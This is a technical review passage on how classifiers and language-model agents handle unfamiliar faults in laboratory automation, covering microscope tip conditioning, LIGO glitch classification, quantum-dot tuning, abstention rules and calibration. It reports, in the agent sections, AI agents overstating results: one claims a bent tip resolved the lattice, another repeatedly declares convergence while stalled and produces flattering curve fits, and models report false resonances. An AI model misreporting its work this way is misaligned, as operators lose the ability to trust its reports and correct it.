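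One example comes from LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Its detectors pick up frequent bursts of instrumental noise, called glitches, and a program named Gravity Spy sorts pictures of them into classes. A new kind of glitch, which researchers named 589 Hz, appeared in the fourth observing run. *Advancing Glitch Classification in Gravity Spy* (2024) reports that the older version of the classifier labelled one 589 Hz glitch a "Whistle", an existing class, with a confidence of 0.972.

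The program did have a "None of the Above" class, but *Utilizing aLIGO Glitch Classifications to Validate Gravitational-Wave Candidates* (2020) had already warned that the program's answers were mostly limited to the predetermined classes, and therefore required a confidence of at least 0.95. The 589 Hz glitch would have met that threshold. A classifier learns a class for unknowns from examples, as it does any other class, and nobody has examples of a fault that hasn't happened yet.

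A tip classifier with only two labels can still lead to the wrong remedy for a fault it was never taught. Its "bad tip" label covers every fault that spoils the image, but the label also selects the remedy, and voltage pulses can't straighten a bent wire. For a bent wire, the chance that an attempt works is zero in the earlier formula for repeated conditioning, so a loop that stops only on "good tip" will stop only when the classifier wrongly accepts the tip. At DeepSPM's estimated false accept rate of 4.4%, and assuming independent errors, that would take about 23 attempts on average.

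### Shifted data, missing categories and identical readings

Sometimes the correct label is on the classifier's list, but the data no longer look as they did in training, a problem called distribution shift. *Microscopy is All You Need* (2022) gives examples from microscopy, including new acquisition settings, contaminants on the surface and a probe that has changed after touching the sample.

Even a routine part replacement can change an instrument's images enough to make a classifier much less accurate. Zhang, Kailkhura and Han (2020), in *Leveraging Uncertainty from Deep Learning for Trustworthy Materials Discovery Workflows*, trained networks to recognise 30 batches of an explosive from electron-microscope images. Replacing the microscope's filament, which emits the electrons, made images of the same material look different even at the same brightness and contrast settings. On one batch,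 the accuracy of three kinds of network fell from 84–92% to 70–73%.

When the imaging conditions are known, it may be possible to predict such a loss. Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025), in *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, trained more than 12,000 networks to outline nanoparticles in simulated electron-microscope images. Performance worsened smoothly as the focus and lens errors moved away from those used in training. They compared the two sets of conditions by the overlap

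$$\sigma=\frac{\int |T(q)|\,|T'(q)|\,dq}{\int |T(q)|^2\,dq},$$

where $T(q)$ and $T'(q)$ describe how strongly the microscope transmits detail of each fineness $q$ in training and in use. An overlap near zero means that the new images carry little of the detail the network learned from. The measure has limits that Rangel DaCosta and Scott acknowledge: it does not explain what happens when the atomic structures themselves are new, and lens errors are hard to measure precisely in a real experiment. An STM has a further problem, since the tip's apex largely determines how it transmits detail, and the apex is hidden.

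An unmodelled state is a real condition that matches none of the classifier's categories, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong. More training images of the known categories won't help. Somebody has to recognise the new condition before anyone can add it as a category.

In other cases two states produce the same readings. If state $A$ and state $B$ are equally likely to produce the measurement $x$, Bayes' rule gives

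$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

When two states produce the same measurements, a classifier can do no better than name the more common one. Cheng and colleagues encountered a harmless example when an operator turned their crystal by 120°. Its atoms form a square pattern, which looks the same after every quarter turn, so the pattern in the images appeared to have turned by only 30°. The images can't show whether the crystal turned by 30° or 120°, but the operator knew because he or she had turned it.

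Experts can face the same ambiguity without realising it. Alonso Perez and colleagues saw bright lines exactly where they expected hydrogen bonds in their force-microscope images of flat molecules. The lines were almost as bright as ordinary carbon bonds, although the calculated electron density there was more than ten times lower. They attributed the brightness to electrons shifting as the probe approached. Another group then showed that a simple model in which the end of the probe bends aside is almost enough to produce such lines. Both explanations put the lines in the same places, and the only sign of a problem was that the lines were too bright.

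### Conditioning by language model

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a language model could condition a tip by reading the images itself, without a trained tip classifier. Their software, Quailbot, gave the model a restricted set of instrument commands and returned fresh measurements after each action. The researchers used tungsten tips on a crystal of iron telluride held at 4.5 kelvin.

People first taught the agent to pulse the tip, to "shake" it by pressing it repeatedly into the surface, and to distinguish dirt on the surface from a faulty tip. The agent saved what it learned as notes and had 40 by the end of this training. In its last practice run, the operator still had to send two messages. At one point the agent was changing a setting so gradually that each shake lasted far longer than it had planned.

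Two later runs had no human messages between the launch prompt and the final report. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started with a tip that the team had deliberately damaged so that it produced doubled images. The agent shook the tip with the control gain at a tenth of the value it had learned. It withdrew when a scan showed something rising towards the tip. When a supposedly clean area turned out to contain debris, it made its next move 50% longer. After 70.8 minutes, it had a tip that resolved the atomic lattice.

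The second run used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and a different tip. By then the coarse positioner, the motor that carries the tip between distant areas, had jammed, and the agent was told this in its launch prompt. The agent made four moves of 200 to 500 motor steps and checked the result of each, whereas every move in the first run had exceeded a thousand steps. It delivered a good tip after 116 minutes of operation. The two identical pulses with opposite effects, described earlier, come from this run, so the agent had recovered from damage caused by its own repair.

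A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, received the same prompt and faced the same jam. It soon lengthened its moves to between 1,000 and 3,000 steps but made no other adjustment for the jam, and it never delivered a tip.

### How good were the delivered tips?

Cheng and colleagues set a numerical score beside the human expert's verdict on each final image. The score uses a Fourier transform, which separates an image into waves of different spacing and direction. A regular lattice produces four sharp peaks at a known spacing, called Bragg peaks. The score measures how far they stand above their surroundings:

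$$\text{BraggZ}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{S_i-B}{D}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the strength of peak $i$, $B$ is the median strength of the background at the same spacing, and $D$ is the typical deviation from that median. The score rose from 20.7 to 295.4 in the first run and ended at 79.5 in the second. Every tip an agent delivered scored between 79.5 and 295.4, while the starting tips scored 20.7 to 41.6.

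Part of the first run's rise may come from the imaging settings. The team took the starting image at 1 volt and 10 picoamperes and the final one at 0.1 volts and 200 picoamperes. By the tunnelling formula, the change brought the tip roughly 2.3 ångströms closer to the surface, where the lattice usually stands out better. The score also depends on the sample, and small protrusions on the surface lowered it in the second run. Cheng and colleagues sensibly set no pass mark, and the expert also looked at the image and its transform. This still tests only imaging, and in the tin phthalocyanine study, 56 of the 86 tips that passed the image checks were unfit for spectroscopy.

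Two successes are also weak evidence, because a system that succeeded in only 30% of its runs would succeed twice in a row 9% of the time. All the runs were on one microscope and one material within two weeks. One failure by the smaller model is not enough to tell how much the choice of model matters.

### Three faults outside the lessons

The team bent a tungsten tip and loaded it without telling the agent. After some conditioning, the agent reported that it had resolved the lattice. This was a false accept, and the operator rejected it. Without a person watching, measurements would have begun with a bent tip. The agent continued and reached a stable tip over a clean area, but it couldn't resolve the lattice and stopped after trying every available procedure.

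The agent noticed that the current kept jumping to 3 nanoamperes, a sign that the tip was touching the sample, and that the jumps came over smooth areas rather than over the debris. It suggested that the tip had a second tunnelling point. That may have been right, since the side of a bent wire could touch the surface away from the apex, but the agent never suspected the wire itself. The human operator who took over also failed to restore the tip, reaching a score of 46.0 with lattice peaks in only one direction. Cheng and colleagues accept that the agent's observations may not have been enough to identify a bent tip. An optical microscope would show the bend immediately, but the agent didn't have one.

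With a fresh, straight tip, the next run failed after 222 minutes. The agent judged that the tip had improved, but every area it could reach was full of impurities, so it stopped and recommended replacing the tip or reshaping it mechanically. The operator turned the sample holder by hand to expose new surface, and the agent delivered a tip 29 minutes later after one mild shake and no pulses. The tip had probably already been almost ready, so there was no need to replace or reshape it. Nobody had taught the agent that the holder could turn, and its software had no command for turning it.

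The positioner had first jammed in an earlier run, and the agent was not told at the start. It noticed that the tip was landing abnormally and guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding epoxy. It therefore commanded longer moves, which would have made sense if the tip had been travelling, but it was stuck. The agent later realised that its records showed how many steps it had commanded, not how far the tip had moved. The operator then told it about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage. Even so, the next 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres, which the team later measured by tracking the same impurities across images. The run eventually ended with a tip that the expert accepted.

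The jam, unlike the bent tip, showed up in data the agent already had. If the same impurities are still in view after thousands of steps, the tip has not moved. Comparing images earlier might have exposed the fault.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the agents kept to explanations from their apprenticeship: several points on the tip, surface dirt, or a move onto the epoxy. A language model can name a bent wire or a jammed motor, so the agents' reasoning, not a fixed set of outputs, limited the causes they considered. They still did better than a simple conditioning loop, because they noticed readings that contradicted their expectations and stopped when they had no methods left to try. The loop would have kept pulsing until its classifier made a mistake.

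### Similar failures in quantum laboratories

The quantum-sensing agent of Isogawa and colleagues, whose leftover calibration error affected its later measurements, also had the evidence it needed to identify the error. Once a person suggested such an error, the agent re-analysed its data without taking new measurements and found that a pattern shifted by an offset fitted better than a single frequency. The agent ran on GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. In the later test on the project's records, the same model proposed the offset in 34 of 100 runs at that setting and in 11 at the lowest.

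More reasoning therefore helped the model propose a hidden cause, and newer models did better at every reasoning setting. But when the models had only the data and the pulse sequence, more reasoning also produced more of the false resonances described earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model tested, reported them in 27% of the empty measurements at the lowest setting and 45% at the highest. Both results may occur because models propose explanations more readily when they reason more.

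*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that kept using a method after it had stopped working. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to cancel magnetic noise from the 60-hertz mains supply at a trapped calcium ion. It generated an opposing field and adjusted the field's overall strength and timing. This helped at first but then stalled, because the coil and amplifier delayed each frequency in the noise by a different amount, so no single timing worked for all of them. The agent repeatedly declared that it had converged.

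The operator had to redirect it to correct each frequency separately. The operator also caught faulty curve fits that would have made the result look better than it was. The ion's signal, which at first collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds, eventually lasted about 1.5 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the individual physics questions in a fresh session, and it answered all of them correctly. They conclude that the agent had the knowledge but that its long record of tuning two settings led it to keep tuning them. This is plausible, but by asking well-posed questions they also showed the model where to look, which is much of what the operator had contributed. They acknowledge that the test can't measure whether an agent would reframe the problem unprompted, and that their account is based on one campaign. They propose, among other remedies, starting a fresh session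 whenever a fit is poor and adding a second agent that supervises without doing the work itself.

### Flagging an unfamiliar input

A classifier can also help by signalling that an input is unlike its training data. One common signal is the entropy of its probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which is zero when one category gets all the probability and highest when every category gets an equal share. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of producing those probabilities. The first was a single network. The second ran one network 16 times with random parts switched off. The third, a deep ensemble, averaged 16 networks trained separately from different random starting points. Such networks tend to agree where the training data constrain them and to disagree elsewhere.

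The tests covered three kinds of unfamiliar image: images taken with the new filament, images of batches outside the original 30, and ordinary photographs of things like cats and birds. The new-filament images were the hardest to detect. Only the ensemble could find many of them without many false alarms, and the other two methods were of little use. On the unknown batches, all three methods gave a randomly chosen new image a higher entropy, meaning less certainty, than a known one more than 70% of the time. The ensemble separated the photographs from the crystal images almost perfectly. The method with random parts switched off gave a photograph the higher entropy only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

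The change that was hardest to detect therefore still did harm, reducing accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. An ensemble doesn't prevent that loss either. Its accuracy on the affected batch fell from 89.5% to 70.9%. *Probing electron beam induced transformations on a single defect level* (2022), which used ensembles in an automated electron microscope, suggests that their uncertainty is a useful guide when the shift is small. When the shift is large, the main benefit is a better chance that at least one of the networks still works. Ghosh, Sumpter and Dyck (2021), in *Ensemble learning and iterative training (ELIT) machine learning*, proposed that a person or a program pick the network that suits the new conditions. This avoids stopping the experiment to retrain, but the person or program must be able to recognise a correct output.

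False alarms also matter because new faults are rare. Suppose one scan in 100 shows a new fault, and a detector flags 70% of those scans and 10% of the normal ones. Only about one alarm in 15 would be real.

At LIGO, a redesigned classifier gave the 589 Hz glitch a confidence of 0.348 instead of 0.972. It still labelled the glitch "Whistle", but the low score could prompt a person to look. *Gravity Spy* (2023) describes how volunteers and LIGO scientists then examine unusual glitches. The volunteers propose new classes, some of which are eventually added to the classifier. For one class, volunteers and scientists assembled training sets independently, and the classifier performed similarly with either. This process works well for an observatory that records the same glitch many times. A microscope may encounter a fault only once, and a state that produces ordinary-looking readings will not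 trigger an alarm.

### Do general-purpose agents handle new faults better?

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study set in a simulated chemistry laboratory. Wang, Sun and colleagues further trained a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on images of robots succeeding and failing at laboratory tasks. The table shows how often the model correctly judged whether a task had gone wrong, before and after this training.

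| Test scenes | General model | After specialised training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 59.5% | 90.8% | 31 |
| New background | 68.3% | 85.6% | 17 |
| New objects | 64.9% | 79.2% | 14 |
| New background and objects | 62.8% | 71.0% | 8 |

Specialised training helped in every test, but most of its advantage disappeared when both the objects and the background were new. The general model did slightly better on the new scenes than on the familiar ones, so the new scenes were not simply harder. The specialised model's ability to find the moment of failure fell more, from 77% to 41%. These tests changed the surroundings but not the kinds of fault, so they measure distribution shift and don't show what happens with an unmodelled state.

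For a known question under stable conditions, a simple rule can beat an agent. Isogawa and colleagues found afterwards that a single threshold on signal depth classified all 96 of their measurements correctly, though they already knew the correct answers when they chose it. GPT-5.5 reported many false resonances when it judged the measurements one at a time but very few when it received all 96 together, without labels, presumably because it could compare them.

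The general agents have an advantage over a tip classifier because they can combine evidence it never receives, such as where a current spike occurred or whether a move had any effect. This let them doubt a plausible reading and stop. There is much weaker evidence that they can identify a new fault. In the three laboratories, a person usually made the decisive suggestion, and no study has yet given the same hidden faults to an agent and to a narrow classifier with an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. Until one does, it is safer to let a tested classifier judge the familiar states, use the agent to look for contradictions, and treat the agent's diagnosis as a guess to check before the instrument acts on it.

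## When should the classifier decline to decide?

A classifier should abstain when acting on its best guess would be worse, on average, than looking again. Most tip classifiers can't abstain, because they must answer "good" or "bad" every time. The best evidence on abstention comes from quantum-dot tuning, where it prevented most failures on devices that were noisy but similar to one another, and fewer than half on devices that varied more.

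### Chow's rule

The theory goes back to C. K. Chow's papers on character recognition from 1957 and 1970, which recent work such as *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites. Chow's rule compares the expected cost of each verdict with the cost of giving none. It extends the earlier threshold formula, in which $p$ is the probability that the tip is good and $C_{FA}$ and $C_{FR}$ are the costs of a false accept and a false reject. If abstaining costs $C_A$, the cheapest policy is to

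$$\begin{cases}\text{accept} & \text{if } p > 1-C_A/C_{FA},\\ \text{condition} & \text{if } p < C_A/C_{FR},\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for equal error costs. If each error costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$, the classifier abstains whenever $p$ is between $c$ and $1-c$.

If a false accept wastes 60 minutes, needless conditioning wastes 10, and another scan takes 1, the loop should accept a tip when the probability that it is good is above 98.3%, condition it when that probability is below 10%, and scan again in between. These times are illustrative, and a laboratory would have to estimate its own.

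| Probability that the tip is good | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of conditioning | Cost of another scan | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.6 min | 9.9 min | 1 min | Accept |
| 93% | 4.2 min | 9.3 min | 1 min | Scan again |
| 50% | 30 min | 5 min | 1 min | Scan again |
| 5% | 57 min | 0.5 min | 1 min | Condition |

If the loop could not scan again, it would accept any tip scored above 86%. It would start measuring with the 93% tip and pulse the 50% tip, and each action would have an expected loss several times that of another scan.

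Given the time lost to each kind of error, abstaining is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 8.6 minutes. Beyond that, the middle band vanishes. The figure of one minute assumes that the next scan settles the question. If each scan has only a 50% chance of settling it, the loop needs two scans on average, and the band shrinks to between 20% and 96.7%. If the chance is only 10%, abstaining takes ten minutes on average, so the loop should act at once.

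A wider band lowers coverage, the share of cases that get a verdict, and normally lowers the error rate among those verdicts. But each further abstention is less likely to prevent an error. At the upper edge of the band in the example, one tip in 60 is bad, so the loop runs 60 one-minute scans to avoid one false accept that would waste 60 minutes. If the band extended to 99%, the scans at its upper edge would take 100 minutes for every false accept avoided. An accuracy figure for a classifier that abstains means little without its coverage, since almost any classifier scores well on the easiest tenth of its cases.

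### When is a score a probability?

Chow's rule needs true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to know exactly in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from the true values. Suppose that only 90% of the tips with a score of 99% are really good. Accepting one then wastes 6 minutes on average, not 0.6, so the loop should have scanned again. The 98.3% threshold was calculated from the time losses, and it is valid only if the scores match real frequencies.

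To measure calibration, researchers sort labelled images that the network has not trained on into bins by confidence score. In each bin they compare the average score with the share of correct verdicts. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. This average can hide a serious fault near a threshold, because most images may fall in other bins. The rule itself needs accuracy only near its thresholds. If the threshold is 80%, for example, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

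The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Researchers choose the constant whose probabilities best fit the held-out labels. Without the correction, if "good" leads "bad" by 5 points, the network gives "good" a probability of 99.3% and the example loop accepts the tip. With a constant of 2, the lead shrinks to 2.5 and the probability to 92.4%, so the loop scans again. Because the leading label never changes, temperature scaling can improve the decision about when to trust that label but not the network's accuracy.

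Checking calibration takes many labelled errors, and a good classifier makes few. If its confidence scores were perfectly calibrated, ten images scored at 80% would contain two errors on average, but would contain none about 11% of the time.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Darulová, Pauka and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous tuning and charge state detection of gate defined quantum dots*, trained and tested their classifiers on equal numbers of good and bad measurements, which is common practice. On a balanced set like this, a calibrated score of 98.3% means odds of 59 to 1 that the tip is good. If a conditioning loop produces a good tip in only one attempt in ten, the odds before seeing the image are nine times lower than in the balanced set, and the same score means odds of about 6.6 to 1, or 87%. For a 98.3% probability that the tip is good, the score would have to be about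 99.8%. This correction assumes that good and bad tips each look as they did in the test set.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. For a 90% guarantee, the method can use 99 labelled images that the network has not trained on. For each image, it calculates how badly the true label fits, for instance as one minus the probability that the network gave that label. The 90th smallest of these 99 values becomes the limit. For a new image, the set contains every label whose misfit is within the limit.

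If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the first 90 places at least 90% of the time, in which case the set contains the true label. The argument doesn't require a calibrated or even an accurate network, because a poor network produces more sets that contain both labels. A tip loop could measure when the set contains only "good", condition when it contains only "bad", and abstain otherwise.

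The guarantee is an average over all images, including those on which the loop abstains. If 30% of the sets contain both labels, those sets always include the correct label, so all the misses fall among the other 70%, where up to 14% of the verdicts may be wrong. Separate error limits for good and bad tips would keep errors from concentrating in the rarer class, but the guarantee would still apply to single images, not to the tip's state at the end of a repair. If a loop accepts 90% of good tips and 10% of bad ones, and one repair attempt in ten produces a good tip, half of its repairs end with a bad tip.

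A closed loop can also break the guarantee's assumption of exchangeability, which is that the new image and the calibration images were equally likely to have arrived in any order. In a loop, the classifier's decisions influence which images come next. When the classifier recognises a bad tip, the controller soon pulses the tip to repair it, but a bad tip that the classifier accepts stays in use and produces many more images. Images that the classifier gets wrong are therefore more common in the loop than in the calibration set.

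*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* shows how far coverage can fall when the assumption fails. Its model predicts the size of droplets in tiny channels, with intervals that should contain the measured size 90% of the time. The intervals did so for 91.0% of the test results from the original data set but for only 55.1% of results from other publications. The difference between the data sets caused this drop and no loop was involved, so the size of a loop's effect is still unknown. Statisticians can restore the guarantee under some kinds of shift if they know or can estimate how much the frequency of each type of input has changed. That is difficult for a microscope tip because nobody can directly observe how often each tip shape occurs.

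### A separate check on scan quality

Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Autotuning of Noisy Quantum Dot Devices*, used a second network to determine when to abstain by grading each scan before it goes to the state classifier. The scans, called charge stability diagrams, plot a sensor's signal against two voltages, and lines appear where an electron enters or leaves a dot. The state classifier classifies the device as having no dot, a single dot on the left, in the centre or on the right, or a double dot.

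A high-quality scan goes to the state classifier. A moderate-quality scan triggers recalibration, such as readjusting the sensor, and a low-quality scan ends the run.

Ziegler and colleagues could not simply use the state classifier's own uncertainty to decide when it should decline. When a scan straddles the boundary between two states, an answer divided between them is correct and helps guide the tuner. On a noisy scan, the same answer may only mean that the network cannot identify the state.

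Both networks were trained on simulated scans. A state classifier trained on about 16,000 noiseless simulations reached 93.6% accuracy on simulated data but only 48.7% on real scans. Adding a single type of noise raised accuracy on real scans to at most 70.4%, achieved with sudden jumps in the sensor signal. Combining noise types raised it to 91.6%, and a network designed for the noisy data reached 95.0%.

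The team also used simulation to set the grades, because they knew how much noise each simulated scan contained. They increased the noise to as much as seven times the level that best matched real data and tracked the rise in the state classifier's average error. Scans counted as high quality until the error had risen by 2.5% of its full range, and as low quality once it had risen by 50%. The grade therefore measures whether a scan is good enough for this classifier, not how clean it looks. The table shows the results for 756 real scans, with error counts estimated from the published accuracies.

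| Grade | Scans | Accuracy of the state classifier | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 607 | 96.4% | 22 |
| Moderate | 135 | 91.9% | 11 |
| Low | 14 | 69.3% | 4 |

Accuracy falls with the grade, as it should, but the check adds much less than the better training data did. It would withhold 149 scans to prevent about 15 errors, raising accuracy from about 95.1% to 96.4%, and more than half of all errors would still pass as high quality. Since it withholds about ten scans per error prevented, by Chow's reasoning the check is worthwhile if a wrong state is more than ten times as bad as a recalibration. For the moderate class alone, a wrong state would have to be about 12 times as bad. This estimate leaves out any improvement a recalibration may bring to later scans. Ziegler and colleagues chose cautious limits and say that users can adjust them.

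Fourteen scans are too few to judge the rule that ends a run. The state classifier still got about 70% of them right, so a laboratory might prefer to recalibrate first and stop only if the next scan is just as poor.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the two networks on stored scans and proposed the full loop but did not run it. When they applied both networks across two large scans, the regions that the state classifier got wrong closely matched those that the quality network graded moderate. The quality network also flagged regions where electrons moved into and out of the dots at unsuitable rates, a fault not among the simulated types of noise. This is encouraging, but a check trained on noise will detect other faults only if they blur the scan in a similar way.

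### Looking again when unsure

In *Robust quantum dots charge autotuning using neural network uncertainty*, Yon, Galaup and colleagues (2024) used a single network for both the classification and the confidence score. Their tuner must trap exactly one electron in a dot. The dot is empty at low voltages, and each line in the diagram marks the arrival of another electron, so the target lies between the first and second lines. To save time, the tuner measures small patches of 18 by 18 points, and the network labels each one "line" or "no line". If it labels noise in the empty region as a line, the tuner's electron count is off by one.

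They compared two confidence scores. An ordinary network gives an output $y$ between 0 and 1, and its score measures how far $y$ lies from the midpoint:

$$\text{confidence}=2\,|0.5-y|.$$

The other score comes from a Bayesian network, in which each weight is a range of plausible values. The program runs the network ten times, drawing new weights each time, and calculates the score as $1-2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ten outputs.

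There were too few errors to calibrate the scores reliably, so Yon and colleagues calibrated the threshold instead. On held-out patches from the training diagrams, they looked for the threshold that minimised

$$\text{errors above the threshold}+0.2\times\text{patches below it}.$$

This treats one error as equal to five extra scans, which amounts to Chow's rule with $c=0.2$. With perfectly calibrated scores, the best threshold would be an output of 0.8, or a confidence of 60%. Searching for the threshold directly corrects for some miscalibration if new devices resemble those in the held-out data. The team set a separate threshold for each label, with a minimum confidence of 50% where errors were especially rare.

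Using five scans looks reasonable if somebody would notice a failure. On the first type of device in the table below, the convolutional network without confidence scores took 152 steps per run and misread about 3% of patches, or about five per run. Only 11% of runs failed, so roughly one error in 40 caused a failure. If each failure requires one repeated run, the average error adds about four steps, and the other two device types give similar figures. This estimate assumes that the patches on the tuner's path were as hard to classify as the rest. An unnoticed failure does far more harm than a repeated run and would justify more scanning.

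When the classifier's confidence in a patch falls below the threshold, the tuner leaves the patch unlabeled and scans more patches along the suspected line's expected direction until a confident result confirms or rules out the line.

On the first device type, withholding a verdict on 4.9% of patches raised the convolutional network's accuracy on the rest from 96.9% to 99.4%. Withholding 8.4% on the second type raised it from 94.6% to 97.4%, and withholding 16.2% on the third raised it from 90.7% to 98.1%. On the third type, nearly half of the withheld patches would have been misclassified, compared with 9% of all patches, so the score was much better than chance at finding mistakes.

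The tuning tests replayed stored diagrams, nine for each type of device, using networks that had not trained on the diagram under test. Each success rate comes from 4,500 simulated runs.

| Device type | Network | Success without confidence scores | Success with them | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, split gate | Convolutional | 88.8% | 99.5% | 152 | 165 |
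| | Bayesian convolutional | 88.2% | 99.2% | 148 | 164 |
| | Simple fully connected | 23.9% | 72.4% | 122 | 194 |
| Gallium arsenide | Convolutional | 72.4% | 80.6% | 93 | 103 |
| | Bayesian convolutional | 55.9% | 75.3% | 92 | 104 |
| | Simple fully connected | 58.4% | 72.8% | 92 | 105 |
| Silicon, overlapping gate | Convolutional | 61.7% | 78.1% | 150 | 193 |
| | Bayesian convolutional | 66.3% | 75.2% | 155 | 185 |
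| | Simple fully connected | 59.3% | 78.0% | 151 | 200 |

Confidence scores reduced failures in every case, by about half on average, but required 22% more steps. The success rate above 99% is the best case. The split-gate diagrams have strong background noise but resemble one another, and they provided about 72,000 patches. The gallium arsenide set had only about 4,300 patches, and its lines curve and fade in different ways. Even with confidence scores, about one in five runs failed on each of the two harder types.

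Classification errors caused most of those remaining failures. Yon and colleagues also ran the tuner with a perfect classifier, which succeeded in 96.7% of runs on gallium arsenide and 92.0% on the overlapping-gate devices. The search strategy therefore accounts for 3 and 8 percentage points of failure, and most of the other 16 and 14 must come from classification errors that the confidence check didn't prevent. Success also varied between diagrams, from very low to nearly 100%. When the training data included other patches from the diagram under test, success on gallium arsenide rose from 80.6% to 92.2%. This fits the general weakness of confidence scores on unfamiliar inputs, where a network can assign high confidence to a wrong classification.

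The Bayesian network took about four times as long to train as the ordinary network and brought no clear benefit. On the overlapping-gate devices it labelled more patches correctly, 92.5% against 90.7%, but its tuner succeeded less often. Its accuracy above the confidence threshold was lower, so more of its mistakes came with high confidence. If the instrument can repeat a measurement, a network that makes more errors may be the better choice, provided those errors receive low confidence scores.

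### Live tuning

Darulová and colleagues' 2019 tuner worked on live devices but could not abstain. Each of its four classifiers chose between two labels, such as good or bad, or single dot or double dot, and each result led directly to the next step.

Yon, Galaup and colleagues later ran their confidence-based tuner on a working silicon device (*Experimental online quantum dots charge autotuning using neural networks*, 2024). The tuner reached the one-electron state in 19 of 20 runs. The one failure came from a mistake in the search logic near the edge of the voltage range, which the team has since corrected. No run failed because of a wrong label, although the network had never been trained on data from this device.

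The 95% success rate is stronger evidence for the tuner as a whole than for abstention, because the main results include no runs with the confidence check switched off. The team used one device, which had low noise and no stray dots. The same method had succeeded in only 78% of offline runs on similar devices. With twenty runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

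A change in the measurement can undo such a result. In *Rapid Autotuning of a SiGe Quantum Dot into the Single-Electron Regime*, Roux, Rivard and colleagues (2025) used a similar tuner with much faster electronics. Its success rate stayed around 90% until they cut the measuring time per point to half a millisecond, when the extra noise reduced it to 58%, or 11 of 19 runs. After they retrained the network on equally noisy data, it succeeded in 18 of 19. They do not say whether the tuner used confidence scores, so the result doesn't test abstention. But like Ziegler and colleagues' results, it suggests fixing the training data before relying on a threshold.

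Faster electronics also reduce the time it takes to look again. A step took about 70 seconds in the live test by Yon's group and about 7 seconds in Roux and colleagues' fastest runs. If a failure means only a repeated run, it wastes less time too, so the best threshold stays roughly where it was. But if a wrong electron count would spoil days of later work, it is now worth having the tuner check many more patches.

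The program in *Fully autonomous tuning of a spin qubit*, published in Nature Electronics in 2026, uses agreement between classifiers instead of a confidence threshold. Its last stage is slow, so a candidate must first pass three classifiers. Each checks for a characteristic blocking of the current, which is needed to read the qubit. The first classifier uses a coarse scan, the second uses a detailed scan, and the third uses measurements of how the current changes with the magnetic field.

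It found a working qubit in 10 of 13 live runs. The other three reached a preset search limit and ended without one. That is safer than a false report of success, since the operator knows the device still needs tuning.

Live tuning has since become much faster. Carlsson, Saez-Mollejo and colleagues (2025), in *Automated All-RF Tuning for Spin Qubit Readout and Control*, report a median tuning time of about 15 minutes and found qubits at 12 settings in one run of under 17 hours. These systems can't be ranked by success rate, because they have different goals and starting points. Weber and Zwolak, in *GANNET*, add that inconsistent measures and a shortage of standard labelled data still prevent fair comparisons.

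Some of the microscopes described earlier can abstain in limited ways. DeepSPM delays its repairs and the bond-breaking system abandons indeterminate molecules, but neither can classify the tip as uncertain. To add that option to DeepSPM's classifier, its builders would need a second threshold, labelled images with scores near both thresholds, and a rule that keeps uncertain images out of the accepted data.

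### What abstention costs

A loop that abstains can stall if repeat scans of the same tip keep giving similar scores. If 16% of scans were uncertain and each new scan were independent, the loop would need only about 1.2 scans per verdict. But a slightly dull tip may score 93% every time, and a rule that always rescans at 93% would never end, so the loop needs a limit on repeats and a fallback. In the example with losses of 60 and 10 minutes, once further scans have stopped helping, accepting any tip above 86% loses less time on average than rejecting it. An experiment that can't tolerate that risk could stop or call a person.

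The spin-qubit program shows how long a cautious search can take. Its successful runs took 38 hours on average, while the three that found nothing lasted between 56 and 95 hours. Those three used more than a third of the instrument time. The strict checks are probably not the only reason, since *Fully autonomous tuning of a spin qubit* also mentions poor barrier settings and weak signals. Still, a program that requires three classifiers to agree will reject some usable candidates, and each such rejection lengthens the search.

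Sometimes using the fallback is worse than accepting the errors it would prevent. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* replayed 107 groups of stored measurements as if each were a new laboratory. At every stage, the program could continue with its model or run a full recalibration. When the comparison included a penalty for recalibrating, no threshold rule tested did better than always continuing. These were offline tests of droplet design, where the next measurement quickly reveals a poor prediction, so the result may not carry over to an instrument whose errors stay hidden.

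Abstention can also bias the data towards easy cases, even when every recorded label is correct. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 molecules, of which 200 are tilted and 800 lie flat. The classifier abstains on half of the tilted ones, because they are harder to recognise, and on 5% of the flat ones. It records 100 tilted molecules and 760 flat ones, so the measured share of tilted molecules is 12% instead of 20%. A stricter threshold would probably make the bias worse.

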